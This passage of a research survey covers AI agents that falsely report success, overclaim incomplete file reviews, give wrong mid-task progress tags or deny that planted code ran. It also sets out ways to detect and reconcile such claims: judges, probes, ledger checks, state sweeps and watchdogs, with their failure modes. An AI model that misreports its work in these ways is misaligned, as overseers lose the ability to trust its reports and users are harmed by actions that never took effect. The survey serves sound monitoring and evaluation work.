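If 45% of runs are false successes, a judge that flags 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes, even if every flag is correct. On the classifier's mix of runs, the judge's recall could have been higher, but its precision would have been much lower. AUROC does not depend on the mix, so 0.83 against 0.64 is the fairer comparison. Advani recommends using the classifier only to choose which runs a person should review, and checking the environment directly when the stakes are high.

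### Why judges fail

Part of the explanation is how agents word their reports. Advani compared the judges' scores for false successes with their scores for honest failures. Both groups had failed, so a good judge would treat them alike, giving a result of about 0.5. The result was between 0.18 and 0.30 for every judge under every condition, which means the judges rated agents that admitted failure as more suspect than agents that claimed success. However, removing the agent's last message raised Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, so that message cannot be the whole cause.

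A judge may also lack the evidence, or have it and fail to use it. Advani gave some judges the full task specification, including the actions the benchmark expected, but the best score was still 0.63, and Advani concludes that the judges did not use the information. Park and Choi's judge, by contrast, made mistakes only when it could not see the measure of success. A stronger model can overcome a failure to use evidence, but it cannot read evidence that is missing from the transcript.

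In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from real programming sessions in public repositories and checked each claim against the session's earlier messages and tool records. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported, and 57 reports had three or more such claims.

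In a separate collection of 339 claims that users challenged and agents then withdrew, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. The agents had often done real work. One merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, and the changes reached the pull request only after the user objected. Another reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy" after a fix, but the health check it relied on was from the previous version. The collection includes only errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted, so it may not reflect how common each kind of error is.

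Yang and colleagues then built a detector by giving GPT-6 Astra instructions based on the kinds of error they had found. On 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, it reached 91% precision and 87% recall. The same model reached 79% precision and 60% recall when given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. Both results suggest that Advani's judges scored low partly because they were older models, although the tasks and measures differ.

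The annotators labeled claims using the same records that the detector read. They left a claim unresolved if they could not judge it from those records, and the evaluation excluded unresolved claims. The 91% and 87% therefore measure agreement with the records, which could differ from the live system. If a log contains a false entry that a process started, as the gateway's log did eight times in Junee's deployment, the annotators and the detector may both accept it.

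In one false alarm, the detector flagged an agent's claim that an installation had created a file, because nobody had checked afterwards that the file existed. The annotators accepted the file's creation as a normal side effect of the command, and they were probably right in that case. But the Gemini CLI agent also relied on the normal effect of a command when it assumed that mkdir had created a folder.

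### Reports in the middle of a task

A long-running deployment depends on progress reports as well as final ones, because the coordinator uses them to decide what to do next. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents on tau2-bench end each message to the customer with one of four tags: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. To find the correct tag, they replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and read the resulting state. The state looks the same whether an agent is gathering information or ready to act, so either tag counted as correct before the first change to the state.

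Of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks, four almost always left out the tag. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were correct in 91–99% of cases before acting and 87–89% after completion, but in only 6–12% mid-task. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong but well-formed tags at that stage named a state the task had already left. For example, the agent reported that it was about to act when it had already changed something. The other 10–18% of these tags marked the task as complete too early. In the shop, a coordinator that read "ready to act" after the billing agent had paid a refund might assign the refund again.

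The researchers caution that such tags do not prove that a model is slow to update an internal picture of the task. Reports can also change when the state of the task does not. In a separate scripted test, the researchers removed a tool the agent still needed and told the agent that another system would handle the unfinished step. Across nine models, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was just as unfinished.

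### Whether newer models report better

Newer models report more accurately in some settings. In the progress-tag study, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were correct at 74–100% of mid-task checkpoints. After completion, they were correct at only 48–64% of checkpoints, and every wrong tag named an earlier stage. Once the researchers removed extra formatting that hid its tags, GPT-6 Astra was correct at all 726 mid-task checkpoints but at only 48.1% of the 135 checkpoints after completion. Some of these errors may come from how the models understood "completed". They often withheld that tag until the customer signalled that the problem was solved, and they often withheld it when the task ended in a transfer to a human.

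In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve recent models on file reviews, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into each model's context window. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line programs. The prompts included an instruction to report the scope of the review and put no pressure on the agents to claim success. A script counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent's context. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each final report with the list of untouched files.

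The agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The table gives the proprietary models' results. Its last three columns are shares of incomplete reviews.

| Model | Touched every file, % | Admitted the gap, % | Did not mention it, % | Claimed a full review, % |
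|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 59.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0 | 24.5 | 1.9 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0 | 17.3 | 18.7 | 64.0 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.0 | 24.4 | 65.9 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0 | 5.1 | 37.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.0 | 9.8 | 56.1 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.0 | 3.8 | 39.7 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 15.0 | 30.0 | 55.0 |

Gemini refused the three code reviews, so its row covers 40 runs instead of 100. Among the four open-weight models, 65–85% of incomplete reviews were misleading in one of the two ways. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were about as likely to hide a gap as less capable ones.

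The false claims also concealed defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. In a further experiment, the researchers required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to subagents (helper agents started by the main agent). This raised the number of complete reviews, but in 83–100% of the incomplete ones, depending on the model, the agent still hid that the review was incomplete.

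The researchers made the reviews demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus, which may have made Anthropic's models look worse. The rates therefore don't apply to other work, nor do good results elsewhere predict good results in these reviews. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of false success in Advani's study, at 13% of its failures, yet all three GPT-5.6 models hid the gap in at least 90% of their incomplete reviews. Advani's highest rate, 79%, came from Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

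Agents that claim success less often are not necessarily more accurate when they do claim it. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites with deliberately added obstacles. Four of six text-based agents declared completion in at least 99% of runs, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. Agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those runs, respectively, had failed.

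### Looking inside the model

If an agent's words are unreliable, the model's internal activity might be better evidence. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier whose input is the numbers a model computes while processing text. They ran three small open models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B, on tasks with missing files or sources and on tasks that worked normally. People labelled a run unfaithful if its report claimed or strongly implied that something had been completed when the run did not support this. Of 3,210 runs, 940 were unfaithful.

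The probe combines the model's internal state at the first step, the last few steps before the report, and the report itself. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, while the judges, which used GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, reached at most 0.84. The probe can also run during the task. When its score passed a threshold, the software sent the agent an instruction to review its evidence before continuing or reporting. Under the prompt that urged Qwen3-8B not to give up, this reduced its rate of unfaithful reports from 80.9% to 19.7%. An honesty prompt reduced the rate to 33.1% without the probe and to 9.8% with it.

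The probe may have learned partly to recognise the tasks. All the unfaithful runs came from tasks designed to fail, and removing the internal state at the first step, before the agent had done anything, noticeably weakened the probe in all three models. Using the probe also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model through an outside provider normally lack. The labels are based on comparing the report with the run, so if a tool wrongly returns "success", a false report of success still matches the run. The study does not test whether the model's internals would give any warning in that case.

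### Honest errors and knowingly false reports

An agent can give a false report because it is mistaken, or even though its context already contains the truth. The browser study includes a clear case of honest error. An agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an Amazon purchase, and the researchers' software sent back a forged message that the request had succeeded. The agent declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Nothing in the transcript contradicted its claim, so even a judge that read the transcript perfectly would have agreed with it.

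In the file reviews, the agents seem more likely to have known their claims were false, because their own records showed which files they had opened. Even so, an agent might have lost track of what it had done in a long session. For this reason, Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent. Xu and colleagues argue that nobody can infer intent from the record of a run alone.

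Other cases are hard to classify. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, chat and their own servers for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its local email set-up and claimed the secret was gone. Its owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. Ash may have confused the local copy with the mailbox or reported success without any basis.

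On another occasion, a researcher asked Ash to record the time of its last check in a file and monitor whether the file was still being updated. Ash started two background programs that had no way of stopping and declared "Setup Complete!" The setup was complete, but Ash did not mention that a short request had become a permanent load on the server. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures happen and did not estimate how often.

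An agent that is honestly mistaken can correct itself once it sees the ledger or the mailbox, whereas one that misreports what it has already seen may do so again, so the distinction matters for the remedy. It matters less for detection, because an auditor that reads the state directly doesn't need to work out what the agent knew. Opening the mailbox exposes Ash's false claim under either explanation, and looking up the order's status exposes the forged success.

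Checking an agent's report against the system works only if the check examines the right state and happens in time. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents ran code that researchers had planted under the name of an ordinary program module. In three of the 13 final reports that mentioned the problem, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. The planted code left a marker file, but some agents later deleted or overwrote it, so only the file system's history showed what had happened.

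## Comparing beliefs with logs, files and live systems

In reconciliation, a checker compares an agent's belief with evidence of the system's actual state, decides which of the two is wrong, and corrects it.

Suppose that at 11:00 the shop's status file contains the entry "refund issued, order 4403 (billing agent, 10:20)". The billing agent's log shows that it requested a 25-euro refund from the payment provider at 10:19 and received the reply "accepted". The provider's ledger shows no refund for that order. The log entry is accurate, but a checker that read only the log would have passed the claim.

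### One reconciliation, step by step

1. Extract a claim that has a definite answer. "Refund issued" could mean that the agent sent a request, that the provider paid, or that the money reached the customer's bank. The coordinator relies on the entry to tell customers that their money is on its way, so the checker takes it to mean that the provider paid.
2. Give the claim a subject, a value and a time. The subject is the refund on the card payment for order 4403, the value is "completed, 25 euros", and the time is 10:20.
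3. Choose the source of truth, which for payments is the provider's ledger. The shop's own database holds only what the refund tool wrote there.
4. Read the source. The checker searches the ledger by payment number, in the shop's live account and not its test account, and stores the answer with the time of the reading.
5. Compare every part of the claim. A refund of 15 euros, or one on another payment, would not match.
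6. Classify the result as a match, a mismatch or unknown. The ledger lists no refund, so this is a mismatch, provided that the ledger is complete up to 10:20.
7. Repair. The checker changes the entry to "refund requested 10:19, not in the ledger at 11:00", and somebody decides what to do about the missing money.

The checker should settle the first three steps before reading any records. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until the claim names its policy, the actions and period it covers, the records needed to check it, and who writes those records. Zhao's example is a firm's statement that "a person approves every external email", which Zhao narrows to emails with attachments in one month. Before each of these emails is sent, the authorization server's log must contain a grant that names the recipient and the attachment.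 For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the server's log holds no grant, so the narrowed claim is false. An auditor who chose which records to use after reading them might have accepted the click as approval. Zhao constructed these records for teaching and ran no agent.

An empty search result counts as evidence only if the records searched are complete. The missing grant proves a violation only if the server's log is complete for the period in which somebody could have issued one. If the shop's provider adds refunds to its ledger only at midnight, a search at 11:00 that finds no refund for order 4403 doesn't prove that none was issued.

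The comparison in step 5 often goes wrong because the check is too thin. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, define success by a postcondition, a yes-or-no test of the state after an action. For an action a that records an invoice, with S′ as the resulting state, the test is

C(S′) = [row exists] ∧ [row.invoice_id = a.invoice_id] ∧ [row.amount = a.amount]

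where ∧ means "and". A check of the first part alone would pass a half-written row. In the same way, a check that the shop's daily report exists would pass an empty file or yesterday's report. Software cannot work out the full condition from the tool call, so somebody who knows the task has to write it, and can leave something out. The condition that the paper gives for activating a customer covers the customer's status and activation time. It omits the welcome message, which the agent is supposed to send exactly once.

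### Which evidence to trust

For the refund, the kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Live read of the ledger | Whether the refund is there now | The query goes to the wrong account, reaches a copy that lags behind, or cannot see unfinished work |
| Receipt from the provider | That the provider completed a particular request at a particular time | The receipt belongs to another refund, or the provider later reversed the payment |
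| Billing agent's log | That the agent sent a request and got a reply | The log records the attempt and not the effect, or lacks entries |
| Status file | That an agent once considered the refund done | The entry is out of date or never had evidence behind it |
| Billing agent's recollection | What the agent will probably act on | The agent repeats its own earlier entry |

The order of the evidence depends on how close it is to the effect and who wrote it. The billing agent wrote both its log and its entry in the status file, so their agreement adds little evidence. In Zhao's example, one email passes because three separately written records agree. The agent's log lists a grant, the authorization server's log shows that a person approved it, and the mail gateway's log shows a delivery to the same recipient. The gateway also computed a hash of the attachment, a fingerprint that changes if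 the file changes, and this hash matches the one in the grant.

Signing a log makes later tampering visible, but it doesn't expose events that were never logged. To find missing entries, the checker needs a second record that the agent does not write and in which every relevant action must appear. The shop could compare the billing agent's log with the provider's ledger. A refund that appears only in the ledger shows a gap in the log, while one that appears only in the log, as with order 4403, was attempted but had no effect.

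A receipt can be genuine and still support the wrong claim, as with the card receipt for invoice 280 that the billing agent filed under invoice 208. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes this problem for agents that show citations and execution logs, which can be well formed but belong to a different claim, action or run. It proposes tying each claim to the exact passage that supports it, the steps that produced it and the version of the source. The paper's check of whether the evidence supports the claim had a false acceptance rate of 7.3% on 384 test pairs, and 9.4% on previously unseen kinds of failure.

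The ranking changes when a claim is about the past. If the provider paid a refund at 10:20 and reversed it at 10:50, a live read of the balance at 11:00 doesn't show the payment, but a dated receipt proves it happened.

### Why "unknown" has to be a third outcome

If a check can return only "match" or "mismatch", it has to guess in doubtful cases. Suppose the provider's ledger is unreachable at 11:00, when the software checks the refund for order 4403. Returning "match" leaves the customer without the money if the refund failed, and returning "mismatch" may trigger a second payment if it went through. If the check can also return "unknown", the software can read the ledger again later or refer the case to a person.

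Zhao's decision rule requires more evidence to support a claim about all of an agent's actions than to contradict it. One proven violation contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records cover every action, and each action must conform. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. In the example, nobody can tell whether a person approved one of the emails, because the agent's log contains no grant for it and a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour.

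*AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) describes a platform for assigning work to agents and controlling what they may do. In its tests, an independent grader reads a list of the effects the task should have, a ledger of the effects the outside service committed, and the final state. The final state alone can hide a repeated action. If an agent sets a delivery address twice, the address looks right and only the ledger shows two changes. The grader needs the list of expected effects to tell a forbidden repeat from two actions that the task called for.

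Where evidence is missing, the grader records "unknown" and gives a range. If v of n cases are proven errors and u are unknown, the true error rate lies between v/n and (v + u)/n. For example, if a check of the shop's 200 claims finds 6 mismatches and cannot decide 14, the mismatch rate is between 3% and 10%. Dropping the undecided claims would give a single figure of 3.2%, which leaves out this uncertainty.

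In one of Hong's tests, the supervisor let a mock service commit a delivery, held back the reply, killed the worker process and started a new one. When the new worker could look up the operation, it recovered the original receipt with one query. When it could not, it stopped and left the case for a person. AZOWL and a comparison application built on the LangGraph framework behaved alike, and neither sent the delivery again, so the result supports the stopping rule but does not show an advantage for AZOWL. The evidence is thin because Hong's manuscript is a draft by the platform's developer and covers 28 synthetic runs, one for each combination of condition and system. The grader could also read the service's full ledger, which a checker in a real deployment often cannot do.

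### Checking before a retry

Reconciliation is especially useful just after a timeout, when an agent is about to act on a belief that may be false. Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper, a layer of software around each tool call. After an ambiguous reply, the wrapper waits, checks whether the call had its intended effect, and repeats the call only if it did not. It also attaches an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving server detect and ignore repeated requests.

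The study tested it in a simulator with agents running on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The simulator injected timeouts after requests had been sent, delays before changes became visible, partial writes and conflicts with other processes. The probability of a timeout was 5% at the low fault level, 20% at medium and 35% at high. The study ran each method 25 times per task at each fault level, for 300 runs in total, and both faced the same sequence of faults.

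| Task and fault level | Success, blind retry → wrapper | Runs with duplicate effects, blind retry → wrapper | p-value for duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer, medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer, high | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice, low | 100% → 100% | 32% → 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice, medium | 96% → 96% | 52% → 16% | 0.0157 |
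| Invoice, high | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% | 0.0002 |

The wrapper reduced duplicates in all six settings, but two of the reductions miss the usual significance threshold of 0.05, contrary to the paper's summary. In the invoice task at the high fault level, blind retrying succeeded in 96% of runs but duplicated something in 76%, so an evaluator should count effects as well as successes. The comparison favours the wrapper, however, because the prompt told the other agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. A current agent without those instructions might do better.

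A separate experiment on the customer task at the medium level compared the wrapper's parts. Blind retrying succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%. An agent that checked but never retried succeeded in 80% and produced duplicates in 20%, while the full wrapper succeeded in 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. Mansoor and colleagues call the last two comparable and conclude that most of the benefit comes from checking.

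The study's verifier can return "unknown", which matters when a change takes time to appear. But if the answer is still unknown after the last attempt, the published procedure returns "failure". A billing agent that received this result would believe the refund had failed, which is the error the check was meant to prevent. With the study's limit of one retry, the procedure as printed also returns "failure" right after the retry, without reading the response. The software used in the study may differ. A safer wrapper would pass "unknown" on to the agent.

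A larger benchmark, *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), shows where checking stops helping. It pairs every run that contains a fault with a fault-free run of the same task, and counts recovery only among pairs in which the agent succeeded in the fault-free run. Sah, Sah and colleagues tested checking before a retry on four workflows, with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. They added this method after the main study, so the result is exploratory.

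| When the fault strikes | Recovery with blind retry | Recovery with a check first |
|---|---|---|
| Before anything changes | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the reply | 43% | 75% |

The 26% comes entirely from one workflow, a cloud deployment. The check found the new service already in place, so the agent skipped the second deployment and switched traffic to that service. The other three workflows failed every time. In one of them, an interrupted command had left behind a lock file that blocked Git, the version-control program. Sah and colleagues conclude that seeing the state does not help unless the agent also has a permitted way to repair it.

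Help from the receiving server was more effective against lost replies. In the standard set-up, only three of the twelve test workflows used servers that recognised idempotency keys, and agents that sent such keys recovered in 33% of cases. When all twelve did, recovery rose to 97% and no duplicates occurred. UndoBench derives its keys from the task and the contents of the call, so a second legitimate refund of the same amount within one task could look like a repeat. Mansoor and colleagues reduce that risk by adding a time period to the key, but a program that recomputes the key after a long delay may produce a new one and lose the protection against duplicates.

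### Making beliefs explicit enough to compare

All these checks require beliefs to be stored in a form that software can compare. A summary such as "customer prefers email, asks about billing, is on the Growth plan" is hard to correct when only the plan changes. tianpan.co (2026), a practitioner's essay, recommends a separate field for each fact, stored with the version of the source it came from. If the entry "order 4411 awaits shipment" in the status file came from version 17 of a database row and the row is now at version 18, a program can flag the entry without interpreting its text. The flag means only that something in the row has changed, perhaps the customer's telephone number, so the checker still has to read the row. The essay also reports that more than a third of stored facts about users were wrong within three months, but it cites no source.

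Two research systems go further and have the agent maintain its beliefs in a separate structure. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PoS (Progression of States), which represents the world as entities, their states and the relations between them, and marks each state and relation with its origin and a confidence level. It also lists what the agent still has to find out and achieve. After each action the agent drafts an update, and a component called the Belief Sentinel checks the draft for internal inconsistencies, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed, and for contradictions with the latest observation or earlier evidence from the run. The agent then revises the draft before relying on it.

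PoS scored higher than all the compared methods with each of three language models on four benchmarks, two of which required the agent to carry out tasks and two to diagnose faults or illnesses. When the consistency check was removed, Qwen3.7-Plus's success on simulated household tasks fell from 88.8% to 73.9%, while its accuracy on medical diagnosis fell only from 45.0% to 44.5%. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to how often an agent has to reconcile changing states and observations. On a benchmark of software faults, accuracy was 24.3% when the model was given the raw history and 38.8% with PoS, but PoS used about five times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). The Sentinel alone accounted for nearly half of PoS's tokens.

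The Sentinel compares beliefs with what the agent has already observed and doesn't check the system again. If the orders agent last read order 4411 at 09:30 and the customer cancelled at 09:40, the agent's belief that the order awaits shipment is still consistent with all the evidence in the run. PoS would give the shop a clean list of claims to check, but the checker would still have to query the database.

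*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates the agent's estimate of the current situation from its lasting beliefs about how the environment responds to actions. Each lasting belief is a rule of the form C ∧ A ⇒ Y, meaning that under condition C, action A produces the observable result Y. In the shop, one rule could be that when a card is valid (C) and the agent requests a refund (A), the refund appears in the ledger within a minute (Y). A test can support the rule, contradict it or be inconclusive. It is inconclusive if nobody established that the card was valid or nobody read the ledger. Neither the event that suggested a rule nor a success that came from using it counts as new support. These restrictions guard against the false confirmation an agent can get from rereading its own notes.

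The most relevant experiment tested EvoBelief in MiniGrid, a simple simulated world of rooms, keys and doors. After 20 of 40 episodes, the researchers changed which key opened the door without telling the agent. When the old rule failed, EvoBelief withdrew it, ran new tests and adopted a new rule. In the hardest of three variants, it solved 62% of episodes before the change and 95% after it. In the other two, its success rate rose from 78% to 82% and fell from 83% to 78%. Without learned rules, the same system solved almost no episodes in two variants and about half in the third.

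EvoBelief could therefore help with beliefs about how a tool behaves, such as what "accepted" means in a provider's reply. Finding out whether the refund for order 4403 arrived still requires a lookup. EvoBelief's experiments also act on the environment, which is harmless in a simulated room but could cost money in a payment system. The researchers suggest explicit risk limits or human approval for such cases.

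### When agents disagree

Once several agents record their beliefs in the same format, a program can compare them without access to any outside system. A conflict, such as the one over the refund for order 4390, shows that at least one agent is wrong but not which one. For that refund, the provider's ledger matches the coordinator's belief.

Some conflicts disappear when the checker fills in each claim's subject, value and time. For example, one agent may use "refund issued" for a request and another for a completed payment. When the conflict is real and the claim has more than two possible values, both agents may be wrong. One may have recorded a refund of 40 euros and the other 45, while the ledger shows 35.

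Taking a vote is risky because agents copy from one another. If the orders agent has copied the billing agent's entry on order 4390, the false belief wins two to one. Recording where each belief came from shows that those two votes rest on one piece of evidence, the timeout, while the third rests on the customer's message that the money had arrived. The deployment should treat the refund's status as unknown and stop all three agents from acting on it until somebody has read the ledger.

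### Repair as a decision

A mismatch may mean that the agent's belief is false, that the system is in the wrong state, or that the record used for the comparison is wrong, so detecting one isn't enough to decide what to fix.

For order 4411, adding the cancellation to the status file corrects the belief. Tianpan.co recommends that such an entry point to the one it replaces. The correction also has to reach the coordinator's report and any action that was based on the old entry, such as a courier booking. Ding and colleagues argue that every outside effect should link back to the records that justified it, so that a bad record can be traced to a limited list of effects to repair. Few systems are ready for this. Only 27 of the 435 works they coded offered any way to roll back a change.

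Order 4403 needs two repairs: correcting the false entry "refund issued" and getting the customer the money. If the provider accepted the refund request and then rejected it because the card had expired, sending it again will fail in the same way. A bank transfer would work, but it needs the customer's account details, and the owner approved only a card refund. The billing agent should correct its entry, then stop and ask the owner. Hong tested a similar rule. When a delivery address changed after a person had approved it, both systems sent nothing, and AZOWL's component asked the approver a new question.

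Automatic repair does harm when the record is wrong, because it replaces an agent's true belief with a false one. Suppose the orders agent ships order 4420 on Monday and writes the courier's tracking number in the status file. The warehouse scanner fails to update the database, so the row still reads "awaiting shipment". That night, a program that treats the database as the source of truth finds the mismatch and overwrites the agent's entry, erasing the tracking number that could have exposed the mistake. On Tuesday, the orders agent reads the new entry and ships the goods again.

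The storage workflow in UndoBench failed in much the same way. After an interrupted upload, the agent's query could not return the unfinished parts, so the agent uploaded the file again. Across the four workflows, faults partway through a change led to duplicate effects in 54% of trials even when the agent checked first, compared with 82.5% when it retried without checking.

For order 4420, the shop should have used the courier's system as the source of truth, not the database row. A program can safely correct beliefs on its own if it keeps the old entry and its evidence. Before it ships goods or makes a payment to fix a mismatch, it should find a second record, written by a different person or program, that agrees with the first. If the two records conflict, it should leave the decision to a person.

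## Scheduled sweeps, their timing and their cost

The false entry "refund issued" for order 4403 could stay in the shop's status file for weeks. The billing agent believes the refund is finished, so it has no reason to check again, and the shop has received no error message. Only a check that runs even when nothing seems wrong would find the entry. A state sweep is a scheduled check of this kind that reconciles every belief on a list with its source of truth.

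### What can start a check

| Trigger | Example in the shop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | The billing agent wakes every 30 minutes and signals that it is running | False beliefs of an agent that runs normally |
| Alert set off by an event | The payment provider returns an error | Drift that causes no event |
| Check before an action | The orders agent reads order 4411 before booking a courier | False beliefs that lead the agent to do nothing |
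| State sweep | A program compares all 200 claims with their sources every few hours | Harm done between two sweeps, and claims missing from the list |

False success is the typical case that event alerts miss. AAIF's *agent observability what to track first*, a guide to monitoring agents, points out that an agent can stop early and report success without causing an error, so standard error monitoring "stays green". A check before each action also misses order 4403, because the billing agent plans no further action on that order.

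A scheduled pass over all agents doesn't always check what they believe. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that reads 236 agent workflows and scores them for quality and effectiveness. Such scores can reveal behavioural drift, but not whether an agent's beliefs match the actual state of the system.

### What OpenClaw's heartbeat would need

By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes, or every hour with some login methods for Anthropic's models. In February 2026, when Shapira and colleagues ran their agents on it, OpenClaw prompted each agent to follow a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md and to answer HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention. The software hid that answer from the user. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the checklist is now part of the scheduled job and the silent answer is NO_REPLY, although the software still accepts HEARTBEAT_OK.

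To turn this into a state sweep, an operator would first have to change the checklist. One example item in OpenClaw's July 2026 documentation, "anything urgent in inboxes?", requires a judgement. A sweep needs claims that are either true or false, with a source for each, such as "order 4411 awaits shipment: read its row in the orders database". The operator would also have to remove the silent answer, because it looks the same whether the agent has read 200 rows or none.

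By default, the heartbeat runs in the agent's main session, so the model's context includes the conversation in which the agent formed its beliefs. One option starts each heartbeat in a fresh session instead, and another leaves most or all of the workspace files out of the context.

Scheduled heartbeats also sometimes fail to run. If the agent is busy, OpenClaw skips an ordinary heartbeat and waits for the next one, even though a busy agent is the most likely to be changing things. There is also no fallback timer. In April 2026, the user augmentedthinker found that an evening heartbeat had never run because the gateway, the background program that schedules heartbeats, had frozen. *3 Hours of Silence*, by linou518, describes eight agents that went without heartbeats for three hours because of a configuration rule, while their messages piled up. That post is a weak source because a company's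 own agents wrote it for the company blog. But Shapira and colleagues also saw scheduled jobs fail often until an upgrade on 10 February.

A sweep on the same scheduler would stop whenever the scheduler does. A separate program, preferably on another machine, should therefore check for a report from every sweep and raise an alarm if one is missing.

### A watchdog that logged "normal"

A check can also run on schedule but miss a failure because it tests for the wrong thing. Tencent Cloud Developer's *What 5 Hard‑Earned Lessons Reveal About Running Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a condensed republication of a developer's account, describes a four-day trial of six agents on a programming project. The watchdog agent checked for crashes and abnormal log entries every ten minutes. On the second day, it logged "normal" 68 times while another agent hung, because the hung agent's log was empty and so had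 no abnormal entries.

At ten-minute intervals, 68 checks take more than 11 hours. The summary also lists an 11.6-hour outage on the first day during which monitoring reported "normal", so it may list one incident twice. On the third day, a monitor made the opposite error. It killed an agent because the agent's log had stopped growing, although the agent had been changing many files.

The log was empty because the operating system held the output back until the process ended. CLI Agent Spec calls this an *output buffer deadlock*. When a program's output goes to a file or another program rather than a terminal, the standard C library and Python collect it in blocks. In the spec's example, nothing arrives until 4 KB have accumulated, so until then a working program looks the same as a hung one.

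Log growth is easy to measure. Bernstein's *ProgressWatch*, part of a program that runs coding agents, samples every registered log every 30 seconds by default. Sampling more often doesn't help if the signal is wrong, since checking an empty log 680 times reveals no more than checking it 68 times. Checking whether files in the agent's folder had changed would probably have given the right answer on both days.

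OpenClaw's *Health checks* describes a similar fault in conventional software. A chat account could be connected and able to send replies but unable to receive messages, and the gateway still reported it as healthy. OpenClaw now checks separately whether the gateway is running and whether it can accept work. Its health command still returns "ok: true" whenever it produces a report, even if the report lists blocked messages.

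### Designing the sweep

The shop's status file supplies 200 claims to check, but it omits anything the agents didn't record. If the billing agent issues a refund by mistake and never records it, the file has no entry to check. The sweep should therefore also take each new refund in the provider's ledger and look for a matching entry in the file.

A scheduled sweep can also test rules that should hold across many records. CleverThis's *system watchdog*, a set of instructions for an agent that monitors a software project, contains numbered audits of this kind. One checks that every large work item links to a parent item and that each unfinished large item has at least two smaller tasks.

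A sweep may run out of time or money before it reaches the end, so it should start with claims that change often and do the most harm when false, such as those on refunds and orders about to ship. If an earlier sweep confirmed a claim and the version number of its database row hasn't changed, a program can skip the claim without calling a language model. The program shouldn't skip a claim that no sweep has confirmed, because it may have been false from the start.

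The sweep should use read-only credentials, since an error in its comparison could otherwise spread to many records in one unattended run. The CleverThis watchdog has wider permissions and can send an agent to mark a test as skipped when its failure blocks the project's main branch. This makes sense if the test fails at random, but if the code is wrong, skipping the test removes evidence of the bug.

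Finally, the sweep needs a report that lists what it did not check. The shop's 11:00 sweep might produce this one:

| Claims about | Listed | Match | Mismatch | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 90 | 86 | 4 | 0 |
| Payments and refunds | 70 | 55 | 1 | 14 |
| Tasks | 25 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Files, processes and permissions | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

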